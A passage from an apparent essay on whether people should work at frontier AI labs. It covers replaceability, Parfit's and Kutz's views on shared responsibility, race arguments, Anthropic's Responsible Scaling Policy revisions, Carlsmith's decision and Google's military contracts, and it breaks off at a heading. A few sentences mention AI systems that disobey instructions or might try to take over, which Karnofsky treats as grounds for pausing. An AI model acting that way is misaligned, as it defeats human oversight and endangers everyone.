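The subtraction is also too simple. Suppose Ann would add 100 units of progress to a lab's models, and Ben, the next candidate, would add 90. The lab gains 10 units by hiring Ann. But if another lab then creates a post for Ben, he adds his 90 units there. The industry gets 190 units, compared with 90 if Ann had not joined it. Her decision therefore adds 100 units to the industry, the same as if nobody could have replaced her.

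Ben may instead take a post that would have gone to Carla, who would have added 80 units. If Carla then leaves the industry, it gets 190 units instead of 170. If she instead moves to a third lab and takes the place of Dev, who would have added 50 units and now becomes a teacher, the industry gets 270 units instead of 220. Provided each person would add as much at one lab as at another, the people in the middle of the chain add the same amount either way, so the industry gains Ann's 100 units minus whatever the person who leaves would have added.

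The same chain runs in reverse if Ann refuses. Ben takes her post, Carla takes his, and a lab hires Dev from outside. So the industry loses 50 units, even though Ann's lab loses only 10. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called this chain of replacements the Iteration Effect and used it to criticise the simple subtraction. MacAskill conceded in a footnote that replacement could be considerably more complex than his example. The industry's total is the better measure for someone worried about a catastrophe that any lab could cause, unless some labs are much more careful than others.

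How far the chain runs depends on whether the number of posts is fixed. If it is, somebody always ends up outside. If labs hire everyone who is good enough, then nobody takes the desk that Ann refuses, and the industry loses all 100 units. Economists study the cases in between by estimating the elasticity of labour, as Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, explains. For example, if people like Dev end up filling six in ten of the posts that people like Ann refuse, and the rest stay empty, each refusal costs the industry an average of

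0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 units.

The answer probably varies between jobs at the same lab. A lab needs a certain number of office managers and can find many people who would do the job well. But it may create a post for an exceptional researcher, and if it offers that person several times the usual salary, it presumably expects the next candidate to be much worse. If researchers are already queuing for chips to run their experiments, though, a new researcher takes some chips from colleagues and so adds less than their talent suggests.

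80,000 Hours, which had done much to popularise replaceability, later gave it less weight. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it wrote that someone who is a good fit for a position probably isn't especially replaceable. It also thought that anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable needs a detailed analysis like the one it had done for doctors. More simply, it suggested asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

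The excuse that someone else would do the job is weakest for the people whose work speeds up AI the most, because they are generally the hardest to replace.

### Parfit's five mistakes

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 workers at frontier labs together create a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people. That is 800 million expected deaths. Dividing responsibility equally gives each worker 80,000 of them. Responsibility could instead depend on how much difference each worker makes, in which case someone who raises the risk by one in a million is responsible for 8,000 expected deaths.

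In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that people make five mistakes in "moral mathematics". The first is to measure the good you do by your share of what a group achieves. He imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water, who can all be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Four people are ready to do this, and you could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your share is a fifth of a hundred lives, or twenty, which seems better than ten. But the four would save the miners without you, so if you join them, you save no one extra and the ten other people die.

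Your share of a rescue can also understate the difference you make. In another version, only four people can reach the platform and you are one of them, but you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is only twenty-five lives, but all hundred miners die if you leave, so you ought to stay. Parfit's rule in both cases is to compare what happens if you act with what happens if you don't, and Sophie's subtraction follows the same rule.

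The two figures for lab workers differ because the workers' shares must add up to the total, but the differences they each make need not. If each of the 10,000 workers makes a difference of 8,000 deaths, those differences add up to 80 million, a tenth of the total. When one person leaves, the others can do most of that person's work, but if everyone left and nobody could replace them all, the whole risk would disappear. In Parfit's second rescue, the differences add up to more than the total. Each of the four people makes a difference of a hundred lives, which adds up to four hundred, although there are only a hundred miners.

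A worker's share also depends on whom you count. If you include a million customers and suppliers, each lab worker's share falls from 80,000 deaths to about 800, even though nobody has acted differently. Someone deciding whether to take a job should therefore use the difference it makes. The figure of 8,000 expected deaths measures that difference only if it already accounts for a replacement. If it instead compares hiring the worker with leaving the job unfilled, and a replacement would raise the risk nine-tenths as much, then taking the job adds 800 expected deaths.

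But a person who considers only the difference their own act makes may be making the second mistake Parfit identified, ignoring the effects of what people do together. Suppose two people shoot you at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed you. Each can truthfully say that you would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

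Parfit needed a way to keep innocent people out of the group who harm you. You would also have survived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire a killer. So he defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

This doesn't quite answer the excuse that someone else would do the job, because both gunmen fire, whereas George's rival only *would* have made weapons. If equally able people were ready to replace the staff of every lab, the present staff could all resign and the danger would remain, so by Parfit's test they wouldn't be the group who cause it. The group would have to include thousands of people who have never worked on AI, which seems absurd.

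A lab can replace one engineer, but the industry couldn't replace 10,000 without a long delay. The excuse that someone else would do the job may therefore be true of each worker but not of all of them together. Parfit thought that people in this kind of position should ask whether they belong to a group that could produce a better outcome, and whether they could persuade it to act.

The third mistake he describes is ignoring very small chances. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore the same chance of killing a million. If each of a reactor's many parts had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a disaster, and there were many reactors, a disaster would happen fairly soon. A lab worker who dismisses a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction makes this mistake, especially when thousands of colleagues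 are doing the same.

The fourth and fifth mistakes are to ignore effects that are tiny or too small to notice. In Parfit's example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thought each acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each instead takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry.

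The bandits' excuse differs from George's because if one bandit stayed at home, every bowl would contain one more bean, whereas George's refusal might leave the number of weapons unchanged. An engineer who says that their work is too small to matter is making the bandits' excuse, and both Parfit and Glover show why it is a bad one. The engineer can't rescue it by saying that AI becomes dangerous only above some threshold of ability, because nobody knows where the threshold is, so each improvement has some chance of crossing it.

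### Taking part without making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks it is wrong to begin by asking what difference one person makes. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, describes two assumptions that most people grow up with: that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could have controlled whether it happened. In *Complicity* (Kutz, 2000), he pointed out that large organisations cause many of the worst harms, and that no one member makes much difference to those harms. If individuals are accountable only for their own effects, then nobody is accountable for these harms, because an organisation consists entirely of individuals.

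Kutz's main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which caused a firestorm. Any one airman could have said that the city would have burned without him. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz argued that the bombing was nevertheless something each of them did, because each meant to play his part in it. He called this a participatory intention, and he thought it enough to make a person accountable for what the group does, whether or not that person's contribution made a difference. The intention alone doesn't settle how much blame each airman deserves.

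On this view, replaceability is no defence for an engineer who sets out to help build a frontier model. But the comparison with Dresden is imperfect, because the airmen took part in an attack on a city, whereas nobody at a lab is trying to cause extinction. Lab workers would be accountable for jointly building a powerful system and exposing other people to its risks, if doing so is wrong.

Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a person can be complicit in a wrong by knowingly contributing to what someone else does. Unlike Kutz, they don't require the person to share the wrong's purpose or join in any common action. They do, however, require a contribution that helps, or at least could help, to cause the wrong, which Kutz does not.

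Lepora and Goodin grade blame for complicity by how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on their book, breaks these down further. Responsibility depends on whether the person acts voluntarily, knows they are contributing, and knows the act is wrong. The size of a contribution depends on factors such as how central and how close it is to the wrong, whether it can be undone, and whether the person helped plan the wrong. Someone can deserve some blame without sharing any of the wrongdoer's aims, but a bank teller whom a robber forces to hand over money deserves none, despite contributing to the robbery.

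Replaceability makes a contribution less essential, but that is only part of one of these factors. Ann's code is still in the model even if Ben would have written something similar.

A pretraining researcher scores highly on nearly every measure of complicity. The work is central to the model, and the researcher chose it, knows what it is for, and wants the model to be more capable. The work is also hard to undo, because a better training method remains known once someone has found it. "Complicit" may even be too weak a word. Lepora and Goodin's 2017 summary of their book distinguishes accomplices from people who commit a wrong together, each of whom bears full responsibility for it. The researcher is one of the people committing the wrong if the wrong is building the model, but an accomplice if it is the executives' decision to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

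A safety researcher may contribute too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a lab will use its safety research to make AI more powerful if it can. A researcher who knows this contributes knowingly, even if they want the lab to slow down. But Lepora and Goodin's grade is only *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against an act before we consider the good the act does. If the researcher's work makes extinction less likely, that good may well outweigh the blame. Dividing the total equally would assign this researcher 80,000 deaths, the same number as a colleague who makes the model more dangerous.

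The office manager would also get 80,000, which is another reason to distrust equal shares. Office managers work voluntarily and may know as much about the danger as anyone who reads the news. They arguably mean to contribute to what the company does by keeping it running, so they may pass Kutz's threshold. But their contribution is remote from the model, they don't plan its training, and almost any competent person could do the job. By Lepora and Goodin's factors, they would bear very little blame, though not necessarily none.

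These grades can't establish that the lab is doing wrong. If it is acting permissibly, none of the three is complicit.

### The price of clean hands

A consequentialist can accept all of this and still think George should take the job. If his refusal means that a more zealous chemist makes deadlier weapons, more people will die, and a consequentialist cares more about those deaths than about George's integrity or whether he is to blame.

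Glover discussed this question in connection with a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which says roughly that a lie may enter the world, and even rule it, but not with my help. Glover thought someone who lives by this principle may be keeping their hands clean in a way that harms others. He suggested that we like the principle partly because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot a captive and still think he ought to have done it.

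Williams answered the charge of squeamishness by arguing that George's discomfort expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary. Glover replied that such feelings can be mistaken. An atheist raised in a religious family may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning, and is right to ignore the guilt. George therefore needs a reason to trust his feeling, and so does a lab worker who feels uneasy about their job.

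MacAskill's best counterexample to the view that taking part is always wrong is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him, so any objection to working for an immoral organisation has to allow for what he did.

But Schindler also ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Few people would admire a manager who ran them at full speed, kept the profits, rescued no one and explained that somebody else would have done the same. A pretraining researcher who works as fast as possible, and whose only justification is that someone else would do the job, is in a similar position, though building AI is nothing like arming the Nazis.

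The excuse that someone else would do the job is therefore much more useful for supporting a plan than for removing blame. If someone takes a job to do something their replacement wouldn't, their reason depends on facts about replacements, which they can check. But someone who took the job for the money and only later thought about the other candidates would have taken it even if there had been none.

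## Can it be right to join a lab in order to make AI safer?

Many people at frontier labs took the job because they think AI is dangerous. They expect to do something there that the person hired in their place wouldn't do, and that no one could do from outside the lab. Whether that makes it right to join depends on what the job actually lets them do, and on how much their work also helps the company build a technology that they think might kill everyone.

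### Access and influence

Labs usually have their strongest models for some time before anyone else can use them, and a safety researcher may learn little about how a new model behaves by testing a weaker one. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists other advantages of working inside a lab, such as more computing power and strong collaborators. An employee who writes the rules for releasing a model can also talk to the people who will have to follow them.

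In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that a model needs at each level of ability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic, credits the policy with making the company build much better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky doesn't think this would have happened without something like the policy. Researchers could design the filters, but other teams had to run them, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get the companies that resell Claude to use them. A critic, who admitted to having spent only about five hours on the question, replied that about ten hours' effort would still get round the restrictions on any model, which would hardly delay someone making a weapon.

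Other companies may copy a good policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months, and Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But insiders often fail to get the changes they want. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, reportedly because the company hadn't given their team the fifth of its computing power that it had publicly promised, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours thinks the chance to change a company's culture is a bonus and shouldn't be a big reason to join.

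### The race argument

The race argument is that a careful developer should stay at the frontier because less careful rivals would otherwise lead. Anthropic made this argument in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic feared that less responsible companies would take the lead and that it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit." Anthropic kept this reasoning in version 3.4, from July 2026.

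Karnofsky adds a political reason. A company leading the race can credibly propose ending it without a winner, whereas one that has fallen behind looks as if it only wants to stop others from winning. He thinks that if Anthropic paused today, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

People at every lab can argue that the other labs would be less careful. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, which added a competitor to the race. If careful people keep reasoning this way, they may create the race that they use as an excuse for taking part.

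Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He therefore doesn't see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company carries on only because the others do and all would prefer that everyone stopped. If he is right, Anthropic can't end the race by stopping. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that founding the company made anyone safer. The argument also depends on a careful company doing something different with its lead when the danger is greatest.

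### What delay costs

People who work on AI can also appeal to its benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure nearly all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

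He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a chance *x* of killing everybody at once. Launching now then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Much depends on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

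Developers could also wait while researchers make AI safer, though people would go on dying in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's models the best delay is no more than a few years, but it is longer if the risk starts very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. He thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a system to test, so he recommends reaching that point quickly and then being ready to slow down before full release.

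Bostrom's models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. He gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population each year. Suppose launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a year's research would cut that to 19%. Out of every 1,000 people alive now, launching today saves 800 on average. At Bostrom's death rate, 25 of them die during the year's wait and the launch saves 81% of the rest, or 790, so waiting is worse. At the real death rate, only about 8 die during the wait and the launch saves 804, so waiting is better.

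Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only people alive today. When he posted the paper on a discussion forum, he stressed that he had left out the aim of minimising existential risk, and he wrote in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In 2003 he had argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay could be worth a small reduction in that risk. Someone who joins a lab because they believe the whole future of humanity depends on these years can't easily use his new argument for speed, because it leaves out future generations.

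In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's models imply that older people have more to gain from an early launch, but Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Neither he nor most other people have agreed to take that risk.

When a researcher makes models more capable, the benefits are still worth counting. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, bringing it forward by an hour would save about 7,000 lives. Counting only people alive now, that is nearly as many as the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction. To tell whether their work does more good than harm on this count, the researcher would have to know which of these tiny effects is larger in their case, and I doubt anyone can.

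### Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy for about seven years, then left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the description of the character and values that the company tries to give Claude. He published an essay about the decision, and one reader said it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in that. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also didn't think anyone had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. As he saw it, the plan was either to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in a hurry, when people could no longer fully check the AIs' work. He didn't think medical and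 economic benefits currently justified the risk, and he suspected that even a selfish person would do better to wait at least a few years.

He could hold these beliefs and still take the job, because they concern what the world should allow, and he was deciding what to do in a world that does allow it. He wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. It doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down while its rivals carry on, and still less that nobody who worries about safety should work there. Similarly, a doctor can think the law should ban boxing and still work at the ringside, because the fights will go ahead and the boxers will need her.

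He also thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual authority, and he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But his decision didn't depend on Anthropic being good overall. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually strengthen it, he wrote, but their own work may counteract the harm. Suppose a lab raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A researcher whose discoveries lower the risk by two in a million, and whose help to the company raises it by one in a million, still makes the world safer.

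Carlsmith's position is consistent, but it relies on judgements that outsiders can't check. He warned that imagining the world without Anthropic can mislead, because its staff would be doing something else in that world. He also chose not to explain what other work he had considered. This omission is important because a reader argued that he could do more good by campaigning for a treaty to restrain every company. Carlsmith supports that kind of restraint, but he thinks people also need to learn how to make AI safe, which is the work most pauses would allow time for.

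Better instructions won't help with AIs that disobey them, and those AIs may pose most of the danger. Carlsmith gave this objection some weight but thought the work on instructions was worth trying, partly because he would learn how a lab operates.

He was least convincing on whether it can be wrong to help a harmful organisation even when the results are good. He had a fairly strong intuition that people he knew who did safety work at AI companies, such as Hubinger, were right to do so, but an intuition about one's acquaintances and future colleagues is weak evidence.

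Someone who thinks no company should impose this risk should at least support rules to prevent it. A reader asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith answered that he favoured the right kind of global ban but hadn't yet worked out how much public support a safe technology should need. He said he might still sign.

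### Which job, and at which company?

80,000 Hours' recommendation is "it's complicated". It last revised its advice substantially in August 2024, so its views of particular companies are rather old. It favours jobs that aim directly at the worst dangers, such as alignment research, some governance work, writing the rules for releasing models, and security to prevent model theft. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, including sales, personnel, and research to make models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

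It also said that work done after a model's main training, such as adapting it for a product, did less to bring dangerous AI closer. That now looks wrong for some of this work, because OpenAI has since made its models far more capable by teaching them to reason.

80,000 Hours prefers companies that acknowledge the risk of catastrophe and have people working on it. On this basis, in 2024 it favoured Anthropic, OpenAI and, to some extent, Google DeepMind over Meta, although it had serious concerns about OpenAI's leadership. It advised applicants to look at what a company spends money on, because employees tend to believe in their employer and will describe it flatteringly. The choice of company matters more for some jobs than for others, because good security is probably useful even at a reckless company, while good publicity for that company is harmful.

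80,000 Hours broadly agrees with Karnofsky and Carlsmith that some safety-minded people should join labs, but the three views aren't independent. Both men used to work at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

### Speed and cover

The main objection to joining is that labs bring dangerous AI closer and leave everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful, and Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers have helped speed up AI. One reply is that going slowly now could make progress more sudden later. If companies stopped improving their models while chip makers kept making chips, anyone who resumed could advance very quickly. OpenAI has used a similar argument, but 80,000 Hours pointed out that it sounds less sincere from a company whose chief executive is trying to get the world to build far more computing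 power.

A better reply is that safety researchers speed up AI development less than most of their colleagues do, though they still contribute something. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Researchers regard this as a way of aligning AI, but it also made models much more useful and arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

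Critics also worry that safety staff make a dangerous company look responsible. The staff may also make its products possible, just as a boxing match can't go ahead without a doctor if the rules require one. This second worry is greatest at a company that keeps its promises not to release a model until the safeguards meet its standard. If a company would release a model regardless, its safety team can only make the release safer. If it would otherwise have waited, the team's work brings the release forward, which is harmful if the safeguards meet the company's standard but don't work.

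Carlsmith published his criticisms of Anthropic so that nobody would mistake his joining the company for full approval. This is a good approach for a well-known writer, but few people will read an ordinary engineer's essay about why they changed jobs.

### Colleagues, pay and shares

People also tend to adopt the opinions of those around them. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company and to avoid depending on its salary. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined, so others can see whether his views change. He didn't promise to keep them, because his new colleagues might have good arguments. But someone whose views have drifted will usually think that good arguments changed their mind.

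In a comment on his essay, a reader asked why he was willing to accept shares in Anthropic. The reader thought that people who might have to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum if they decide it is unsafe. An Anthropic employee with shares of their own replied that money hardly affected their decisions. They said they didn't notice themselves thinking about the share price when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. They suspected that their friends, their status and a wish not to hurt people's feelings biased them much more.

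Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, which seems right. If colleagues bias people more than shares do, that is a reason to guard against both.

Carlsmith agreed the conflict of interest was real. He thought it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He still planned to accept his shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, freedom and family, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

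Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because someone who expects their donations to save lives has a moral reason, as well as a selfish one, to want the share price to rise. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their shares, and Anthropic matches its early employees' donations at up to three to one.

Owning shares may help an employee persuade colleagues, who can see that the person calling for caution will lose money too. It is less likely to persuade the public, since many people already think companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

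If safety researchers alone gave up their shares, they would earn much less than the people making models more powerful, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. Carlsmith mentioned the possibility of paying safety staff the same total in cash. This seems the best of the proposals, because it removes their stake in the share price without making safety work less attractive. But safety staff would still have a salary to lose, and the executives who make the final decisions would still have their shares.

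### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also change the policies that persuaded someone to join it. Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models would need stricter safeguards, and the company wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't provide them. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy such models without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

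According to Williams and Freund, the first version of Anthropic's old policy let the company relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards, but it moved stricter ones, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into the recommendations for the industry. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, which it doesn't regard as hard commitments. In April,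 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, as any company is.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards in the policy and reserve the right to weaken them if its rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests couldn't show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models did so well on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors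 are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had a further reason. Under the old policy, finding that a model was dangerous could have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models weren't dangerous, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. He also wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this.

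Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy. But a critic replying to Karnofsky recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said the policy was binding, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

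Their defence is reasonable, but it is little comfort to anyone who joined because of the pledge. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, so the company dropped the promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. Karnofsky's part in this also shows that a person who joins a lab for safety reasons can have a lot of influence. He used it to remove the rule that many outsiders valued most, because he believed this would make AI safer.

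The change weakens the race argument more than it weakens Carlsmith's reasoning. Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic three months earlier, had written that he was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. The race argument is weakened more because a careful company's lead makes people safer only if the company will give up some of it for safety. Bostrom considers giving up a lead in this way one of the more attractive kinds of pause, but he notes that any developer's lead is only a few months.

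### Deciding in advance when to leave

In an interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky described what would make him pause if he ran an AI company, stressing that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. No level of ability would be enough by itself, because a very capable AI might be safe. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop and do something else. If it might be able to take over and he couldn't tell whether it would try, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. He would be more willing to pause if governments and other companies would respond by taking the danger seriously than if they would laugh and carry on.

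Lab workers are most likely to face the uncertain case. Karnofsky expects a long period in which companies can't show that their models are safe and can't convince anyone else that the models are dangerous. Throughout that period, his test depends on a political forecast, and someone who wants to stay can always predict that stopping would achieve nothing. He has written a private document on when a company should pause alone, and may publish a version of it.

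People can protect themselves against this by writing down, before they join, what would make them leave. At that point they have no shares to lose and no colleagues to disappoint. Karnofsky's objection to binding commitments applies here too, because it is hard to predict which conditions will turn out to be right, and a badly chosen one might make someone resign just when they could do the most good. But an employee can be stricter than a company, because a company that pauses may never catch up, while a good safety researcher who leaves can usually find useful work elsewhere. The conditions could also require the employee to discuss the decision with people who have no stake in the company, rather than to resign immediately.

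The best conditions are events that are hard to explain away. Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do. 80,000 Hours tells people to watch for a change in their role that takes them away from the work they came to do. Someone who joined Anthropic because of its pledge could have decided in advance to reconsider if the company dropped it. Anyone who relies on the race argument should write down which rivals worry them and what would make that reason no longer apply, as happened for the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb.

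## Are lab workers responsible for how their systems are used?

Someone who joins a lab with a good plan for making AI safer doesn't get to choose the lab's customers. The lab sells access to its model, and some buyers may use it in ways that kill people. Making a dangerous thing and doing harm with it are separate acts, usually by separate people. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife isn't to blame if the customer stabs someone a year later, but he is to blame if he sells it to a man who is shouting threats at his own brother.

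Lab workers can object to how their systems are used without appealing to the long-run future. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's current military contracts, not over speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

### From the user back to the maker

Whether a maker is to blame depends partly on what the maker could foresee, but this doesn't have to be the exact event. A firework company can't know which child will lose a finger this year, but it can be fairly sure that some child will. More specific warnings create stronger duties, which is why the shouting matters in the case of the knife.

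Responsibility also depends on what the person in between knew and chose. Someone else's free, deliberate and informed act can break the link between what you did and the harm that followed. The customer who waited a year made up his own mind. But suppose a pharmacist mislabels a bottle and a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. The nurse acted freely, but she didn't choose to poison anyone, so her decision doesn't excuse the pharmacist.

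A company's responsibility also depends on what it could have done to prevent the harm. It can refuse a sale, set conditions, build in a safeguard or withdraw the product. It is more responsible if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the harm than if only closing down would have.

Responsibility is harder to assign when hundreds of people share the work, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands. Each person can blame the others. That doesn't excuse anyone who knew enough to act, because one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's, as with Parfit's two gunmen. But sometimes each person reasonably relies on somebody else to check, and nobody does. Then most of the blame belongs to whoever divided up the work without making anyone responsible for checking it.

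A general-purpose model makes each of these tests harder to apply. The same model can draft a wedding speech and rank targets for a bombing campaign. An engineer who improves its reasoning improves it for every use and may intend none in particular, so the engineer's link to any one use is much weaker than that of someone who designs a missile's guidance system. But the engineer contributes to far more uses, and can foresee that some will be terrible.

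Unlike a knife maker, an AI company can also train its product to refuse some requests and, when the model runs on the company's own servers, watch for misuse and cut customers off. So "we only make the tool" is a weaker excuse for an AI company than for a knife maker. It is weaker still when the company negotiates a contract with an army, because the company then knows who the customer is and roughly what the customer does.

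### Project Maven at Google

Google's staff raised these questions in 2018, when the company was supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

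The principles fell short of what the staff had asked for, since they allowed other military work. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge, and Demis Hassabis defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, according to News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*.

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work because its secrecy would leave staff unable to find out about a bad use, let alone stop it. They wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. This is very close to step 4 of the hinge of history argument, the claim that influence or participation creates duties, although the signatories based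 theirs on harms already happening.

Google went ahead with the deal, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A Google director left in June, having come to see the decision as "unavoidable", Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner fought the deal from inside the company and then left too. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner blames powerful people and institutions for dropping their ethical promises under pressure.

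Project Maven also continued without Google. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project and was running Anthropic's Claude by 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

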